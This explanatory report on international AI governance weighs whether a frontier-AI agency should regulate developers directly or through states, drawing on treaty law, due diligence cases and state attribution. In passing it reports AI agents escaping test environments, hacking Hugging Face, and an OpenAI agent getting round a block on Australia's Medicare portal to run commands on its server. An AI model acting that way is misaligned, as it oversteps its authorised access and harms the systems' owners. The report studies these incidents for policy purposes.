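# Should an International AI Agency Regulate Companies Directly or Only States?

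## What it means for an international body to regulate a company

An international AI agency would be a body that states create to oversee the most advanced artificial intelligence. As of November 2026, no such agency has binding powers over AI worldwide, though governments, researchers and some of the companies concerned have called for one. International organizations ordinarily place duties on states, but a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the systems in question. A frontier developer is a company or other organization that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The agency's designers must decide whether it would oversee frontier developers directly or leave that to their governments.

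### Treaties and intergovernmental organizations

A treaty is a written agreement between states, under international law, that binds the states that have consented to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines the term in roughly this way and requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. A treaty may also be called a convention, covenant, protocol or charter. An agreement is a treaty only if the states intend it to create legal duties, so a joint statement by heads of government is usually not a treaty, however solemn the wording.

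An intergovernmental organization is a body that states set up, normally by treaty, with its own organs and legal personality. Examples include the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such an organization has only the powers that its founding treaty gives it, expressly or by implication. Its staff can enter a company's offices only if a state has agreed to it.

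The duties fall on states partly because a treaty binds only its parties, and a company cannot normally become one. Another reason is that a state has courts, police and the power to seize assets on its territory. An international organization usually has none of these, so it would need a state's help to enforce an order against a company.

Suppose a treaty requires each state to ensure that nobody on its territory trains a model above a certain size without a safety test. The state is then the addressee, the legal term for the person or body on whom a rule places a duty. To meet that duty, the state passes an implementing law, a national statute or regulation that turns the treaty duty into a duty on people and firms. A developer that skips the test then breaks national law and answers to a national regulator. If the state never passes an implementing law, it breaches the treaty, but a developer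 that skips the test has probably broken no law.

International law usually binds only states, but since the Nuremberg trials individuals have also owed some duties directly under it, such as the duty not to commit genocide. The states that founded the International Criminal Court limited its jurisdiction to natural persons, which excludes companies. However, states have given a few other organizations legal power over companies. International law therefore does not rule out an agency with such power, but states would have to agree to it, which they have rarely done.

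### Five questions inside one

"Regulate" covers several activities, and the founders of an agency could aim each of them at states or at companies.

1. Whom does the rule bind? This is the question of the addressee.
2. Who reports? Someone has to tell the agency which models exist, what the tests found and what went wrong. It could be a ministry or a developer's own staff.
3. Whom do the inspectors visit? They might audit a government's regulator, or they might go to a company's offices and data centers.
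4. Whom does the penalty hit? A state can lose voting rights or trade privileges. A company can lose money, a license or access to a market.
5. Who has a voice in making the rules? The possibilities run from a full vote, through a right to attend and speak, down to nothing.

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants, some of which private companies run, but the international duty to accept inspection is the state's. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts checks on all the nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. Plant operators keep the records, and a national authority normally sends the accounts to the IAEA. A company's duty to let inspectors in comes entirely from its own government. Only member states vote in the IAEA. If its board finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, and any international sanction falls on the state.

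People who want an agency to "regulate the labs" may mean only that it should inspect them, while people who insist that an agency can regulate only states may be thinking only of whom its rules legally bind. The two groups could support the same design without noticing it.

### Few developers, in few countries

An air pollution treaty covers too many factories and vehicles for an international body to deal with each one, so leaving them to national governments is almost the only option. But there are few enough frontier AI developers that an agency could keep a file on each one.

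Frontier AI companies are concentrated in a few countries, so most governments have little hold over them. In *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (November 2026), the Dutch cabinet said it wanted to keep the country from depending too heavily on a few foreign companies for crucial technology. It was still looking into whether to found a Dutch AI safety institute. A state in that position can sign a treaty on frontier models and pass a law that faithfully implements it, but the law would apply to the training of hardly any frontier models, though it could still apply to their sale.

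Developers' staff also have much of the knowledge a regulator would need. In July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own models had hacked other organizations during tests. Outsiders learned of these incidents at least partly from the companies themselves. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited people who work at frontier laboratories and safety institutes to take part in the work of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, apparently to draw on their expertise, as Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. An agency that placed every legal duty on states would still need these people's knowledge.

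National control over a frontier developer already has effects across borders, just as an intrusion over the internet can start in one country and end in another. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export-control decision. The Dutch government faced a parliamentary question about whether Dutch and European users had lost access purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no means of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary responsible for the digital economy, answered yes, and added that all users had lost access. In this case, the governments of users outside the United States had no part in the decision.

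### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint appeal. The official English text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories are leaders and ministers of 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released the statement a day later. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

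The signatories made separate demands of companies, governments and the UN's members:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency (shared reporting of serious safety incidents included) and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
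- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Most of the five questions remain open after this. The call is not binding, and as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, it establishes no agency, technical thresholds or compulsory testing regime. "Mandatory" is therefore an odd word in the first demand, which asks companies to write protocols in which testing is mandatory but does not identify who would require it. A developer's internal rule, a national statute or an international one would all fit the wording. The signatories also do not mention penalties.

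The signatories also did not specify whose compliance the institution would verify. The official English wording, "enable verification", could mean that the institution checks whether a state enforces its own law, that it checks whether a particular company ran its tests, or that it only supplies methods for others to use in checking. Press accounts used firmer language that is not in the official wording. Stanciuc rendered the phrase as "verify compliance", and according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Taken literally, the comparison would put the legal duty on states and send inspectors to companies, but he made it to the Norwegian press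 and it is not in the text.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The American absence probably matters most, because the United States is the home state of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, meaning that they are incorporated or headquartered there. Support for the call grew to 30 countries and the Commission by 22 October, Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026) reported. Leaders of 31 countries joined an online meeting that month, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* (2026). The United States and China had still not signed.

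At that meeting, on 28 October, the Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, argued that countries should recognize each other's safety evaluations, Sabah reported. A developer might then pass one country's evaluation and have it count in others, with no international inspector involved. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for sharing information on AI incidents, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way*. As in aviation, governments and businesses would share lessons from near misses as well as incidents. Neither proposal requires deciding who could punish a developer.

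Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organization AlgorithmWatch, thought the effort too hesitant. In remarks published by cash.ch, he said politicians overlook that they are losing control over the companies that make the technology, rather than over the technology itself. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, he argued, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the European Union and the US government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and he expected that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct. He objects mostly that the call is too slow and too lenient, and his view that public authorities should do the enforcing is quite conventional.

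### Direct regulation, state-mediated regulation and the forms between them

An international body regulates companies directly when it places duties on them or penalizes them. Under state-mediated regulation, international duties fall on states, which then bind companies through their own law.

Under these definitions, whether an arrangement is direct or state-mediated depends only on the first and fourth of the five questions, which concern duties and penalties. An agency could receive reports from developers, inspect their data centers and give them seats in its assembly, and the arrangement would still be state-mediated as long as all duties and penalties were imposed on developers through national law. An agency that could fine a company would be a direct regulator, even if it took reports only from governments and gave companies no say in its decisions.

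In the most state-mediated arrangement, the agency would deal only with government ministries. It would review a government's account of its own AI law and press the government if the law fell short. In the most direct arrangement, the agency would write rules for developers, collect their reports, carry out inspections and issue fines. The home state's main role would be to agree to these powers in advance.

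Some arrangements fall between regulating companies directly and regulating only states. In firm-level monitoring, an international body checks an individual company, regardless of who can punish it. The IAEA's visits to privately run plants are an example. In jurisdictional certification, which Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023, an international body judges whether a state's regulatory system, rather than a particular firm, meets an agreed standard.

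Another mixed arrangement has no agency. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries and the chief executives of nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September call when it launched, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers made their own commitments to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also committed to having mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, during training and internal use as well as after release.

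The signatories undertook to comply with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognize, and those authorities keep oversight. They also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, and recognized the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements between companies and governments, among governments or among companies. They left open whether a cooperation mechanism would help. On the five questions, companies took on commitments in an international text and signed it as governments did, but no international body inspects them or can penalize them.

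Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Google and Meta could stay out because the declaration, like a treaty among states, applies only to those who choose to join. State-mediated regulation removes that choice from a developer through national law, while direct regulation would remove it through the agency's own rules, once the states with authority over the developer had agreed to give the agency that power.

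## What a state owes when its private AI developers cause harm abroad

Under international law, a government already has a general duty to other countries when one of its companies harms them, whether or not it joins an AI agency. Courts and tribunals developed this duty mostly in disputes about smoke, naval mines and rivers. How much an agency's founders need to add depends on what the duty already covers.

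A state is responsible only for conduct that counts as its own and that breaches one of its obligations. The first condition is called attribution. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this test in 2001 in articles that are not a treaty but that courts often rely on. The acts of a ministry or an army are attributed to the state, but those of a private company normally are not, even if the state chartered the company, taxes it and could have shut it down. The exceptions mostly concern companies that exercise public powers or act on a government's instructions. So if one of OpenAI's agents broke into a foreign computer, the break-in would not normally count as an act of the United States.

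However, the United States might be responsible for its own failure to take precautions that it owed to other countries. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, not to guarantee that none occurs. Its best-known application is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take such measures to stop activities on its territory or under its control from causing significant harm in other states. If a state complies with the rule and its companies still cause damage abroad, it usually owes nothing for that damage.

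### Five decisions on harm across borders

The rule is usually traced to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. In its final award of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada therefore had to make sure the smelter did not cause such injury. The tribunal did not have to decide how careful the Canadian government had been, because Canada had largely accepted liability in a 1935 convention.

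The Corfu Channel case added a requirement of knowledge. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, could not establish who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Control over territory did not prove knowledge by itself, but the Court let victims rely on inference because they can rarely gather evidence inside another country. It inferred that Albania knew because Albania had watched the channel so closely that its lookouts would have seen the minelaying. A training run on a company's servers is much harder for a government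 to see than minelaying, unless the company reports it.

Pulp Mills, which the ICJ decided in 2010, is more useful on what a diligent government does. Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on a river that it shares with Argentina, and a Finnish company, Botnia, built one of them. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not notified it properly and that the mill polluted the river. The Court agreed about the notification but found too little evidence of pollution, and the mill kept running. It explained that due diligence requires a government to adopt rules, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise operators, including private ones, for example by monitoring what they do. General international law also requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial activity that might cause significant harm across a border. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a safety test before training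 or deployment, though the Court was considering only environmental harm.

A year later the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, gave an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining. A company may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and Nauru, a small island state that had sponsored one, wanted to know how much it might have to pay if something went wrong. The Chamber answered that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply, which includes passing suitable laws, but does not have to succeed. If the state does this and the company causes damage anyway, the state is not liable. The Chamber also held that measures that were diligent at one time may stop being so as scientific knowledge improves, and that riskier activities call for a stricter standard. On that reasoning, a government that relied on developers'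 voluntary promises in 2023 could not assume that the same policy was still diligent in 2026.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ applied these ideas to harm that comes from countless sources at once. The UN General Assembly had asked what states owe one another over greenhouse gas emissions. The Court held unanimously that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system, and that the standard of diligence is stringent because of scientific evidence that the risk is grave. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The Court accepted that causation is harder to trace for climate damage than for pollution from a single factory, but said it is not impossible to prove. Advisory opinions are not binding, though governments and courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law.

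### Must states already regulate dangerous AI?

None of these disputes was about software. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, nevertheless argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because AI might cause human extinction. The three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong do not rest their case on the no-harm rule. Their argument has roughly this structure:

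1. The development of AI carries a risk of human extinction whose size is uncertain but which is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against grave and irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to all states.
3. Under the right to life in human rights law, states must actively protect people against threats to their lives, as well as refrain from killing them.
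4. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction, without waiting for scientists to agree on how large it is.

For the first premise, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. Many far-fetched dangers also carry a non-zero risk, so the argument probably needs a stronger claim, such as that well-informed people have good grounds to take the risk seriously, and the survey does support that claim.

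The second premise is the most vulnerable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A more modest version of the premise might be defensible, in which precaution helps determine what due diligence requires without being a separate duty. The ICJ used precaution this way in its climate opinion. Under this version, a government could not cite uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing.

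The third premise raises the question of whom a state must protect. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but never ratified. The United States has ratified it but maintains that its duties under the treaty extend only to people on its own territory. That limit would matter a great deal if a model shut down hospitals in Brisbane, but less if a model caused human extinction, because the victims would then include people in the United States.

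Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion leaves governments a lot of room. It requires them to regulate, but the US and Chinese governments could each say they already do.

The no-harm rule also supports a similar conclusion, and it covers lesser harms. It requires states to take reasonable measures against significant harm that starts on their territory. Frontier AI systems can foreseeably cause such harm, and reasonable measures exist, so the states that host or license developers must take them. This argument doesn't depend on the precautionary principle or on how far human rights treaties reach, but it has three difficulties of its own.

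**Foreseeability.** A government need only foresee the kind of harm, not the particular accident. Foreseeability became much harder to deny after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI called the attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Intrusions by AI agents are therefore now foreseeable in a way that extinction, on which experts disagree, is not.

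Causation is in one respect easier to prove for AI than for climate change, because a developer's logs can tie an intrusion to a single agent and a single test. But the developer holds those logs, and the complaining state must also show that a rule the other government failed to make or enforce would probably have prevented the damage.

**Computer intrusion.** The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that do harm through their physical consequences, and reading files on a foreign server is hard to fit into that category. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of experts' view of how international law applies to cyber operations, applies a duty of due diligence to computer systems, but only for operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. Governments disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace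 is a legal duty. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. France and the Netherlands treat due diligence in cyberspace as law, but the United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice that would make it a general legal obligation.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

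The rule can be tested on a real developer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to research public spending on medicine. The portal blocked some of the information the agent sought, and the agent found a way around the block, as Australian ministers explained in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

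In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence:

- On 18 June, early on the 19th in eastern Australia, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.
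- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion, in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

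The public learned of the incident on 24 September. In the email, OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization. Ministers were less worried about the other sites the agent had visited. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called those visits "entirely normal", which is a little hard to reconcile with the failed attempt in the tabled documents.

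The government commissioned a rapid review and, on 10 November, released and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It did not release the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) pointed out. Prime minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review's factual conclusions are therefore known only second-hand. Biometric Update reported that the review found the agent accessed no sensitive personal data, and Albanese called the direct implications minor.

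It is also unsettled whether anyone broke Australian law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the official taskforce's job included considering whether an offence had occurred. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law, but it also reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the intrusion was lawful.

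### What Australia would have to prove against the United States

Australia appears not to have made a claim against the United States. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If Australia did make a claim, it would have to show that the US government failed to meet its own obligations, since OpenAI's conduct is not attributable to the government.

Australia would first need to establish that a duty of due diligence covers computer intrusions at all, and the United States has said it sees no such general obligation. Under Australia's own cautious published position, a state that knows of a wrongful cyber act from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so. The US government almost certainly did not know on 18 June, since OpenAI itself noticed only in August.

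Australia could answer that the United States ought to have known of the general danger. One good piece of evidence is the US directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models six days before the breach. According to Biometric Update, the government acted because it was concerned about a reported way around a model's safeguards. American officials therefore believed that a frontier model could be dangerous enough to justify government intervention, and they had the legal means to intervene quickly. The United States would reply that the directive dealt with foreigners' access to another company's models, and that it had no reason to expect an agent to get out of an internal test at OpenAI. That reply is plausible for the June breach, but it would be much weaker for an intrusion that happened after the Hugging Face incident.

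Next, Australia would have to identify what a diligent government would have done. It might argue that such a government would have required developers to keep agents contained during tests, or to report intrusions at once. OpenAI has since made changes that suggest such measures were feasible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company would notify affected parties immediately and monitor models more closely during training. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion.

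The United States could cite its criminal law against hacking, but that law is aimed at people who intentionally enter computers without permission, so it applies poorly when nobody told the agent to break in. It could also cite its AI policies. A comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, as summarized by Biometric Update, describes the federal process as voluntary and California's duties as binding. Under Pulp Mills, a government that relies on voluntary cooperation would have some trouble showing that it supervises private operators.

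The delay in reporting is a weaker complaint than the Corfu Channel case might suggest. Albania lost that case because it kept silent about a danger, but the Court based its duty to warn on its knowledge of that danger. From August to September 2026, OpenAI knew about the intrusion, and there is no public sign that the US government did. Australia would have to argue that due diligence includes setting up a reporting system, so that a government cannot escape the duty to warn by never finding out. That is a reasonable extension of Pulp Mills, but no court has made it.

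The claim would most likely fail because the harm was too small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names on what Albanese called a non-sensitive portal, and the Associated Press reported that this information later became public. Australia could argue that the unauthorized entry was itself an injury, whatever the agent read. International lawyers disagree about whether a state violates another's sovereignty merely by entering its computers, but the intruder here was not a state. A tribunal would probably not consider this a serious consequence in the sense of Trail Smelter. If it did, the United States could still ask for a reduction in any compensation because the portal was a dated system and Australia's monitoring had missed the intrusion.

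Finally, Australia would need somewhere to bring the case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States has not accepted the Court's general jurisdiction since 1986. Without American agreement, Australia could only protest, negotiate or take proportionate countermeasures against its most important ally.

### The limits of due diligence

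A worse incident would remove the threshold problem but leave other weaknesses. Due diligence works mostly after harm has occurred. In the International Law Commission's view, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. The duties to assess risks and notify neighbours apply earlier. Argentina used them to win part of its case without proving pollution, but the judgment came more than two years after the mill had opened. In the Trail Smelter dispute, the final award came about 14 years after the United States first approached Canada. A developer can train, release and replace a frontier model in a small fraction of that time.

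States also owe this duty only to other states. OpenAI owes Australia nothing under the no-harm rule, and the rule would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because both companies are American. Australia has therefore turned to its own law. It plans a regulator that can penalize developers, and it is considering a criminal offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This offence would impose much the same duty on developers that international law imposes on states. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

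The duty of due diligence also doesn't provide for inspections. Each government judges its own diligence, and another state can challenge it only with whatever evidence gets out. Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI looked for it and then sent an email. As Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explained, a parliamentary committee has since recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems, and suggested that companies training models offshore could satisfy this through the network of national AI safety institutes. Due diligence alone would not entitle Australia to place these evaluators in a California laboratory.

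In 1941, after having technical experts study the smelter, the Trail Smelter tribunal prescribed how the plant was to run. It set limits on sulphur emissions that varied with the season and the weather, and required instruments to record the emissions. The legal duty remained Canada's, but an international body had in effect written the operating rules for one private plant. It could do so because both governments had given it that power by treaty in 1935.

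## When the developer is owned or directed by a state

Australia's legal difficulties over the Medicare breach began because the conduct of OpenAI, a private company, does not count as the conduct of the United States. But governments own some AI developers and direct part of the work of others. If a developer's conduct counts as the state's, the injured country only has to prove that the conduct broke one of that state's obligations, not that the government supervised the developer badly.

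Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a claimant can attribute conduct to a state in three main ways. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, including regional governments. Article 5 covers companies that exercise public powers, and Article 8 covers people and companies that act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Article 5 applies only when national law empowers a company to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", as when a private security firm guards prisoners or an airline carries out immigration checks. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as acts of the state but its ticket sales do not. Training a language model is not normally a public power, so Article 5 would seldom apply to it. The article might apply if a government authorized a developer to decide visa applications with its model.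 The government would then be responsible even if the developer exceeded its authority.

### Effective control and overall control

Most disputes about private groups concern Article 8, particularly how much control it requires a state to have. The ICJ set the standard in 1986, in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed to fight the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for everything the contras did. The Court disagreed, because even heavy subsidies and general control over a dependent force were not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. The United States was still responsible for its own actions, including its support for the contras.

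In 2007 the Court applied this test to the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men in July 1995. Bosnia wanted the Court to attribute the killings to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial support and paid some of their officers' salaries, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). But the Court did not find the Bosnian Serb army completely dependent on Belgrade. The two leaderships had disagreed over strategy, which showed that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence. Bosnia also failed to prove that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or had effective control over it.

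The International Court of Justice (2007) added that a claimant must prove instructions or effective control for each operation, and that the same test applies to every kind of wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed otherwise. Since the court did not relax the test for genocide, it presumably would not relax it for an AI catastrophe. Serbia still lost part of the case because it had breached its duty to do what it could to prevent the genocide, which is much like a duty of due diligence.

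The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had adopted a looser test in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges depended on whether the war was international. According to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic* (1999), a state is responsible for an organized armed group if it has "overall control" of it. The state must help plan and supervise the group's military operations, as well as finance and equip it, but it need not give specific orders. The judges reasoned that a member of an organized group normally follows its rules and obeys its leader, according to *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, in the case law database of the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT.

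That reasoning could extend to companies, which also have hierarchies and internal rules, but the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. Under that test, a government that funded a developer and helped plan its research would be responsible for an intrusion by the developer's agents, even if no official had ordered it. The court noted that the ICTY tries individuals, and that whether a war is international is a separate question from whether a state is responsible for a particular act. It also thought the test stretched the connection between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

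Lawyers still disagree about which test should apply. Rowe (2025) argues that the ICJ's effective control test is too restrictive and that the Court should adopt the overall control test in armed conflict. Even if the Court did so, the effective control test would still apply to a company that trains a commercial model in peacetime.

### Why ownership is not enough

International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when the shareholder is a government. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, a tribunal in The Hague heard American companies' claims against Iran. In one case, the state-owned National Iranian Oil Company had in effect seized an American company's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership, because nobody had proved that the state used its shareholding to direct the seizure. In another case, a dairy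 company had withheld dividends from an American shareholder. The tribunal held Iran responsible because government-controlled shareholders had used their power over the company to have the dividends withheld.

A claimant against a state-owned AI developer would therefore need evidence that the government used its position to bring about the particular conduct that did the harm.

### State laboratories, state funds and private developers

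The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which develops the Falcon models, is among the developers most closely tied to a state. It is the research arm of a government council, so a tribunal might well treat it as a state organ under Article 4. The council belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi rather than the federal government, but the United Arab Emirates is also responsible for its emirates' organs.

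Humain is a Saudi company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. That October, the fund and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, agreed in outline that Aramco would take a significant minority stake and the fund would keep the majority. State ownership alone would not make Humain's conduct attributable to Saudi Arabia. However, the crown prince is also the prime minister, and he could direct the company as its chairman without issuing any government order. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, raises a similar problem. Its investors include Microsoft and the state fund Mubadala, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser.

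Many of China's best-known developers began as private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. The state's influence over them comes mostly from regulation and from the Communist Party:

- Providers of public chatbots generally have to pass a security assessment before release, and the content must reflect "socialist core values", as Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026), in *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, pointed out.
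- A 2017 law obliges organizations to assist the state's intelligence work.
- Many private companies have a party branch.
- In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors.

These powers are broad, but Article 8 requires evidence that officials used them to direct or control the conduct in question. An instruction from a party official would probably count, because international law considers how a state works in practice as well as its formal structure, but the instruction could be difficult to find. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* described China as breaking up its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, with Alibaba split into six entities. But Alibaba announced that reorganization itself. To attribute it to China, a claimant would have to prove that officials ordered it,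 since a company may also reorganize because it expects trouble.

In the United States, the government is an important customer of the main developers. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government can cancel these contracts, but being a customer does not usually give it control over a company. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal is evidence of the kind of independence that the ICJ found in the Bosnian Serb leadership.

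The US government may become a shareholder too. In July 2026, SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reported early talks about giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. Sam Altman also wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute 5 percent each to a public fund. In June, CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* said that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. A 5 percent stake held by a fund that pays dividends to citizens would give officials little or no control over a training run. Even the government's stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel is passive and came without board seats, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026).

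### Three hard cases

Suppose a private laboratory trains a model under a secret contract with a defence ministry, and during a test the model's agents break into a foreign hospital's network. Article 5 probably does not apply, because building a model for the military, like building a fighter jet, is not an exercise of public power. If the contract called for the break-in, the laboratory acted on the state's instructions and Article 8 applies.

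More likely, the contract called only for a model that can find security flaws, to be tested in isolation. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is not generally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. The claimant would have to show that the break-in was incidental to the work and not clearly outside it. Its case would be much stronger if military officers had been running the test, because a state with effective control of an operation is responsible even when someone ignores a particular instruction.

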